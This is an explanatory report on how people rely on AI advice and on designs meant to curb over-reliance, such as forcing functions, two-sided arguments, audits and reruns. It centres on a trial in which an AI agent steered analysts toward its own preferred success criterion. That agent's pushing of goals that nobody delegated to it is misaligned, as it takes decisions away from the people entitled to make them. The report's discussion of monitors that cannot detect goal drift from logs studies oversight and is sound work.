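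The results so far are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people accept an AI's right advice and reject its wrong advice. Designs meant to help people do this succeeded in seven experiments, made them worse at it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the experiments tested novices. The experiments also needed questions with right answers, so their results apply only partly to choices between criteria.

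### Before the advice: asking for a first answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people stop and think before they can accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used such features long before AI. For example, a hospital may require doctors to name a second possible diagnosis before they settle on the first. In a common version for AI, people must give their own answer before they see the machine's.

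In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at photos of meals and tried to replace the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

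| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing steps helped a lot when the AI was wrong, but people given them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three steps didn't clearly differ from each other, so the experiment can't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting.

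Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, so it must have lowered accuracy on questions the AI got right. We can infer from the figures that people answered about 72% of those questions correctly when they saw the suggestion at once, compared with 67% after a forcing step.

The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, their score on a stricter measure, which required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient, rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's score rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. Forcing may therefore be least effective for the people who rely most on shortcuts.

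Agents often propose a plan before carrying out a long task, which gives designers another place to make people think. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

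People who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest errors. They did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than people who got no prompt, so the evidence for using the prompt is still weak. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that got them did worst.

When an analyst checks a criterion, she needs to do something similar to looking for assumptions. A plan to measure yield per dollar assumes that the client cares about costs, and she can ask whether that's true. But Ghosh and colleagues planted faults in the plans, so they didn't test whether people notice a debatable criterion.

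People who form a view before getting an AI's advice don't always keep it. Greenfields analysts who had already taken a side usually gave it up when the agent disagreed. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate.

Writing the view down is useful even if the person later abandons it, because she or a colleague can see that it changed and ask why. Recording the aim and the criterion as well as the answer is probably better. An analyst who has written only "yield per hectare" has little basis for objecting when the agent makes a good case for yield per dollar. If she has also written that the cooperative wants to grow more food for the region, she has a reason to resist the switch.

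The Greenfields board stated an aim, but it was too vague to determine which measure to use. A form that asks for "your goal" would probably have got the same answer, "higher productivity". A more helpful question would describe a case where the criteria conflict, such as whether the programme has succeeded if harvests rise by 5% but farmers earn no more.

### During the advice: both sides, confidence and evidence

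After the Greenfields trial, the researchers suggested that agents either ask for the user's view first or present the strongest arguments for both options, according to IT之家. The trial didn't test either proposal.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested two-sided arguments on questions that had right answers. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and a chatbot, GPT-3.5, to discuss them with. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for each answer. This group got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who had only the chatbot. On its own, the chatbot got 75%, so people could have done just as well by copying its answers.

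That result is discouraging for anyone who wants people to catch a machine's mistakes. It matters less for criteria, because copying the machine can't give a more accurate answer when both options are defensible. The important question then is whether people who want different things choose different options. Researchers could test this by repeating the Greenfields trial with two-sided advice for half the analysts and checking whether the agent's influence falls below 0.72.

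Two-sided advice can fail if the machine writes a weak case for the option it doesn't favour. Such advice also limits the person to the options the machine lists. An analyst who reads strong arguments for yield per hectare and yield per dollar may never think of yield per hour of work, which could matter most to a family running a small farm.

Offering a second option may also help people recognise an AI's correct answers more than it helps them catch its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but didn't clearly improve on the 76 it had got wrong.

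Many products explain a single recommendation instead, which can make people defer more. An explanation usually gives reasons for only one answer, and Ghosh and colleagues describe how people can treat its presence as a sign of competence without examining it. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. An argument about how a cooperative should define success is harder to check than a completed sudoku.

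Giving people time to check doesn't necessarily solve this. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers go online to research GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Half also had research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for testing its own claims, but these gave them no overall advantage.

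Showing people the AI's confidence has also been disappointing. In the experiment with meals, one version displayed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure. People who saw it did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind got better results when an AI assistant showed people less information. They asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were true, and tested ten versions of the assistant. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and quotations, people did better on the sentences it had judged correctly and no worse on the others. But as people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed a verdict became harmful.

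An agent could treat criteria the same way. It could tell the analyst that yield per dollar includes the cost of fertiliser and yield per hectare doesn't, without recommending either. She would lose a recommendation she might have wanted, but she would have to decide for herself whether that difference mattered.

### Second opinions that share a lean

A person who doubts one AI system can ask another, but this helps only if the two don't favour the same option for the same reasons. Suppose an agent chooses yield per dollar in 91% of runs. Two copies working separately would agree about 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²), and nearly all of that agreement would be on yield per dollar. The analyst might take this as confirmation, although neither copy has information about what the client wants.

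The second system shouldn't see the first one's answer, either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight language models that graded 20 texts. Seven of the eight changed their grades when researchers showed them random scores presented as genuine earlier evaluations. In a related experiment, seeing an earlier verdict reduced accuracy by almost 8 points. None of the instructions the researchers tried reliably fixed the problem.

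Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that one AI act as devil's advocate, so that the user has to settle a real disagreement. They warn that similar models tend to converge and can produce "pseudo-debates", so they recommend using models that differ substantially. The paper reports no trial of the proposal.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that several AIs can serve a user well even if none of them shares her aims, provided that some combination of their aims comes close to hers. For example, an analyst who cares about both harvests and costs could learn a lot from one advisor that aims only for large harvests and another that aims only for low costs. Five advisors that all aim only for low costs would tell her no more about harvests than one would.

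A second system from another company may still make similar choices, since both companies may have trained on much of the same text. The user could check by running each system several times on the same open question, without suggesting a side, and comparing their choices. The user could also ask a human colleague who hasn't already consulted the same agent.

### After the advice: logs, reruns and audits

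After the work is finished, a reviewer can ask which choices came from the agent. Few of the Greenfields analysts mentioned the agent afterwards, so the software should keep a record. It could note who first proposed each option, whether anyone mentioned an alternative and whether the person had stated a view. Keeping this record takes almost no effort, but someone still has to read it.

A log can't show whether the agent influenced a person's choice of goal. One analyst may accept yield per dollar as the goal because she has always preferred it, and another because the agent recommended it, but both may type "sounds good". Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. If two runs of a system leave identical records but only one has departed from its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. To distinguish the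 two analysts, a reviewer needs information from outside the log, such as a preference recorded before the agent made its recommendation.

She can also find out whether the choice mattered by rerunning the analysis with the rejected options. Turner, a data scientist, recommends telling the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before he puts his name on an analysis, he also wants to know how the alternatives would change its conclusions.

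AI agents make it easy to run many versions of an analysis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation that ran all 2,430 combinations of nine models, three prompt styles and several other choices. The Greenfields analysis had four choices with two options each, so it had only 2⁴ = 16 versions.

If the programme meets the board's target in 15 of the 16 versions, the board can approve it without worrying much about who made each choice. But suppose it meets the target only in the eight versions that use yield per hectare. The decision then depends on the measure, and the other three choices make no difference. The board would have to choose the measure itself, because averaging the 16 results would only hide the disagreement. Reruns also can't show what would happen under options that nobody listed.

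An organisation can measure how much its staff defer to an AI system by using the trial's coin-flip method on its own decisions. With 100 decisions for each lean, it could measure an influence of 0.40 to within about 0.13. The margin would be wider if the same few people made most of the decisions.

People may behave differently if they suspect an audit. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six of the Greenfields participants correctly guessed that the study was about AI's influence on human decisions. Real audits also raise an ethical problem, because the coin flip would affect real farmers instead of a fictional client. The organisation could limit audits to minor decisions, get its staff's agreement in advance and tell them afterwards which decisions it had tested.

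An audit only measures deference, but it could show whether one of the other designs reduces it. If the agent's influence fell from 0.7 to 0.3 after a company introduced two-sided advice, that would be better evidence that the design worked than a survey of how independent staff felt.

### Reserving goals for people

The Greenfields agent influenced criteria that nobody had told it to leave alone. Li and colleagues propose reserving decisions about such criteria for people. They use the word *anchor* for any point where trusted information or a standard set by people enters an AI system, and they sort tasks by the kind of anchor each needs.

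Software can check a mathematical proof, so people need only check the specification. A long task needs checks along the way. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being right when the earlier steps were right, the chance that 13 steps in a row are all right is at least 51%. For 14 steps, that minimum falls to 49%. A designer who wants at least even odds would therefore put a check after every 13 steps.

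Such checks compare the work with a goal that someone has already set, so an agent could complete all 13 steps perfectly while measuring the wrong thing. For tasks that involve choosing a goal, such as planning research or making policy, Li and colleagues want whoever has authority, whether a person or an institution, to set the goal and approve any change to it. The AI would supply analysis and advice.

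One objection is that an AI might predict what people want better than they can say it themselves. Li and colleagues distinguish finding out what someone already intends from setting a new goal. An agent that predicts the board would prefer yield per dollar gives the board useful information, but the board still has to authorise the choice. This is a claim about legitimacy, so an experiment showing that the prediction was accurate wouldn't refute it. A reader who cares only about good outcomes may still reject it, especially if the board often chooses badly. Li and colleagues leave it to society to judge whether the person in charge has legitimate goals.

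The proposal also depends on someone noticing that a goal is open. Even then, the agent's advice may strongly influence the choice, as it did in the Greenfields trial.

A person who only signs at the end doesn't have much control. Li and colleagues say that whoever signs needs evidence, time and the power to act. Without these, the signer risks becoming a *moral crumple zone*, someone who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. The Greenfields board would need to see the result under each measure well before the vote. It would also need the power to send the analysis back and have the new measure take effect.

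People also need some skill. Li and colleagues note that automation takes away opportunities to practise and leaves people with the hardest exceptions. A board member has to understand what each measure leaves out, even if she can't write the code.

### What the extra effort costs

All of this slows people down, and the AI is often better at the task than they are. In the experiment with meals, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 on the rest. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The figures are rough, and people would probably behave differently with a better AI. But they support the objection that making people stop and think every time would waste much of the benefit of a good AI.

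Designers can reduce the waste by interrupting people less often. Jain and colleagues' AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while a majority vote of people working alone got 80.6%. The researchers then sent people only the 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, on which the AI was least sure. People were right on 71.3% of those and the AI on 60.5%, so combining their judgments raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving people the search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

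This method suits tasks where everyone wants the same thing and someone can check the answer. It could fail badly when the task is to choose criteria. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running the AI 50 times and counting how often it gave its most common verdict, which doesn't distinguish a strong lean from a well-founded belief. The Greenfields agent made the same choices in 91% of runs when nobody assigned it a side. It would therefore rate as very confident, and the system would never ask a person which measure of productivity to use.

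Stopping to ask the person can also be more worthwhile for criteria than for routine approvals. A manager who spent three minutes on each of 200 routine purchases a day would need ten hours, mostly to approve things she wanted anyway. An analyst who spent three minutes on each of the four Greenfields choices would need 12 minutes. In the trial, people with the agent finished about 25 minutes sooner than people without it, so she would probably still save time. She also wouldn't lose any accuracy by overruling the agent, since both options were defensible. But consulting the client might take days, which wouldn't be worthwhile for a choice that didn't affect the recommendation.

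An agent could run all 16 versions first to find out which choices change the recommendation. It would then ask the person about only those choices, before telling her which option it favours. *AI Watchdog* cites a study that gives some support to part of this idea. In that study, it was easier for people to check and steer the AI's work when a data analysis was broken into goals and assumptions they could edit. The agent would still have to recognise when it is making a choice, and it is most likely to miss the choices it always makes the same way.
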